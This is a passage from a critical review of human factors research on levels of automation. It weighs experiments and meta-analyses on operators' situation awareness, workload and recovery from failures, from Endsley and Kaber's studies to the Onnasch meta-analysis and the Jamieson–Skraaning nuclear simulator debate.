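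SA and workload rose together in the telerobot study (r = 0.76), so the students may have had to work harder to stay aware. This complicates the case for intermediate levels, which supporters hope will keep people aware without overloading them. The experimenters also announced each failure, so the recovery times show how quickly students could take over once they knew they had to, but not how quickly they would have noticed the failure themselves.

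The paper's statistics also contain a mistake. Kaber, Onal and Endsley print 9 error degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data a test has for estimating chance variation. With ten people each working at five levels, the number should be (10 − 1)(5 − 1) = 36, or 27 if the test compares only four levels. In a comparison of five levels, the test statistic F has to reach 3.63 for significance at 5% with 9 degrees of freedom, but only 2.63 with 36. The significance levels in the paper fit 36 and 27, so the error is probably in the reporting, not the analysis.

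### Automation for part of the time

A designer can also let a task pass back and forth between the computer and the person, which researchers call adaptive automation. Kaber and Endsley published the experiment from Kaber's dissertation, with its control task and gauge, in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004). They compared automation that ran for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time with fully manual and fully automated control.

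The level of automation mainly affected SA and performance on the control task, while the timing mainly affected workload and the gauge task. People controlled best at a low level of automation. They had higher SA at the intermediate levels, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. SA and performance had not improved together in 1999 either.

People monitored the gauge better the longer the automation ran, presumably because they had attention to spare. But in a real control room, an operator who gives that attention to a second display may miss a failure on the first, as people did in Parasuraman's simulated flights.

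The effects of automation level and timing also interacted, so a designer who takes the best level from one study and the best timing from another may choose a poor combination.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments, including four from papers Endsley co-wrote, to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). The hypothesis is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

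The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by outcome. A condition ranked higher in automation if the computer did more of the same stage of the work, or if it also did a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information. The team gave two conditions different outcome ranks only if their outcomes differed significantly.

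Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Suppose people perform best at the highest of three levels of automation, and the other two do not differ significantly. Two of the three pairs of levels then match the order of automation and the third is a tie, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, τ was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for manual performance after a failure, −0.29 for SA and −0.24 for workload. All four averages fit the lumberjack effect. The results for Endsley's four experiments vary much more:

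| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after failure | SA | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 1995 | – | −0.84 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Moving targets, 1999 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Telerobot, 2000 | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Control task and gauge, 2004 | 0.60 | – | 0.26 | −0.60 |

Situation awareness fell with automation in two of the four experiments and rose in the other two. The workload figure of 0.80 for 1999 looks wrong, because it means that workload rose with automation, but Endsley and Kaber had reported lower workload when the computer did the selecting. If the sign is reversed, the average for workload should be about −0.38, which would strengthen the pooled result.

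Kendall's tau detects only a steady rise or fall. If people do best in the middle of the range, the rise and fall cancel out and tau is close to zero. The telerobot collisions followed that kind of pattern, so tau could easily miss the benefit that Endsley and Kiris claimed for intermediate levels. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no level is clearly optimal, because each added degree of automation seems to bring some risk. Their averages are stronger evidence for the general trade-off than against a good compromise in a particular task.

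The results on failure and SA are also less certain than the result on routine performance. The team used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.06 for performance after failure and 0.10 for SA, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Besides using measurements of SA, the team counted certain mistakes as evidence of low SA, such as following wrong advice from the automation. This repeats the circularity Billings had warned about. Arathi Sethumadhavan's 2009 experiment, one of the 18, offers better evidence, because SA correlated significantly with how long people took to take over after a problem.

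Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off was sharpest where the computer goes from analyzing information to choosing an action, as when a medical system goes from only diagnosing an illness to recommending a treatment. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. However, only two of the six measured performance after failure, and members of the same team had run both.

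The team explained the boundary by the generation effect, which Slamecka and Graf had found with words. By this account, someone who chooses the actions should know more about the situation when the automation stops. The team advised designers worried about takeovers to keep people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. The 1999 experiment supports involving people in carrying out actions, since students who helped carry them out recovered better. It gives less support to involving them in the choice, because comprehension in that task improved when the computer did the selecting.

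### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results applied to skilled people doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they looked at those four experiments separately and found little sign of the trade-off. Three of the four had measured SA, and it did not change significantly with automation in any of them.

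However, the ranking method scores every non-significant difference as zero. In one of the four studies, by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), air traffic controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so it counted as no effect. A few small studies with scores of zero give some reason to doubt the lumberjack effect among professionals, but they are weak evidence against it.

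Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a more direct test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out written procedures with computer support that ranged from none to a high degree of automation. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to limit the loss of coolant. SA rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

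Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The first was that the valve had failed rather than the automation. The computer that ran the procedures kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. This is a fair point about the lumberjack effect as they define it, but counting only automation failures excludes much of the practical problem. On Flight 006, for example, an engine failed while the autopilot worked as designed.

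Their second objection, to the measure of SA, is harder to answer. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important different readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A SAGAT question would have tested whether operators knew the position itself, at a moment when they needed to know it. By the end of a scenario, operators may also have worked out things they had not understood during the failure.

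The crews' ratings make the result less clear-cut. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning show that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and they mark this as support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought the published paper gave these ratings too little weight. The ratings show that the crews felt a difference, but people can find an unfamiliar system awkward and still do the job equally well with it.

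The fourth objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Low statistical power could explain the lack of an effect on failure performance, but not the significant rise in SA. The last objection was that the researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare gains in normal running with losses during a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They reanalyzed the data with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which raised the statistical power to 0.94. Automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely meets the objection about sample size. Jamieson and Skraaning also complained of a double standard, because the critics had accepted indirect signs of SA in their own meta-analysis. The complaint is reasonable,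 but it does not make the importance ratings a better measure.

The 2018 slides describe two other simulator studies of how operators perform with automation. In one, at a French simulator in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on SA, workload or performance in a failure. A table lists the participants as licensed operators, but an earlier slide describes them as mostly engineers. They also worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures, so the study is a poor guide to professional crews.

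In the other study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers used SA scores, task performance, video and interviews to look for moments when crews had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, and process experts then examined each one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. This is a useful observation about skilled crews, but the study was exploratory and depended heavily on the experts' judgment.

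### The automation conundrum

Endsley drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the research. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she argued that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when they need to. She called this the "automation conundrum" and built it into a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, which brings together attention, trust, engagement and the design of the automation.

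The conundrum contains two claims, one about the amount of automation and one about its reliability, and each needs its own evidence. The experiments by Endsley, Kiris and Kaber varied how much the computer did but not how reliable it was, and their SA results conflict. The claim about reliability rests more on research into trust and complacency.

Even if both claims are true, more automation can be safer overall. Suppose one system fails every 100 hours and its operators mishandle 10% of the failures. A better system fails every 10,000 hours, but its operators, who are out of practice and paying less attention, mishandle half. The first system produces a mishandled failure every 1,000 hours on average, and the second every 20,000. The conundrum is most serious where a single mishandled failure could be catastrophic, or where a designer has relied on operators to step in when they are unlikely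 to succeed.

### Levels as a design tool

Beyond the lumberjack effect, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether levels of automation help designers. Kaber had acknowledged that the experiments conflict but still found levels useful and wanted more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would require data on human performance that nobody has, and that a prediction with a poor record does not become useful because designers lack a better one.

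Their most practical example comes from a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which describes airlines that had written policies around a simple ladder of levels. Several gave up the ladder after using it in training and operations. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. Similarly, at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger went through the levels of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber, then asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

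Jamieson and Skraaning had also run into the problem in their own data. For a 1998 nuclear experiment, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices had done. They counted how often each type of device acted, added up how long it was active, and subtracted the work operators did by hand. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. In a real plant, the amount of automation changes with the task, so comparing "high" with "low" automation may really mean comparing different kinds of work.

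In *Situation awareness and the future of automation* (2018), Endsley defended a more modest role for levels. She presented the level as one of several design choices, along with which function to automate and when. This answers the airlines' complaint fairly well, because an autopilot and an automatic throttle can each have their own level, and nobody has to combine them into one level for the whole cockpit. The 1999 taxonomy had already separated functions in this way, although its numbering from 1 to 10 makes it easy to read as a sequence of steps.

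The modest version also makes levels less attractive, because if a level's effect depends on the function, the timing and the task, a designer cannot predict from the level alone how well people will recover from a failure. The conflicting situation awareness results also suggest this. Levels still give a designer a clear way to describe the options before testing them with the people who will do the job.

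They also don't address some design questions. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Two designs could give the computer the same work and still differ on both points. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on either in the research on levels.
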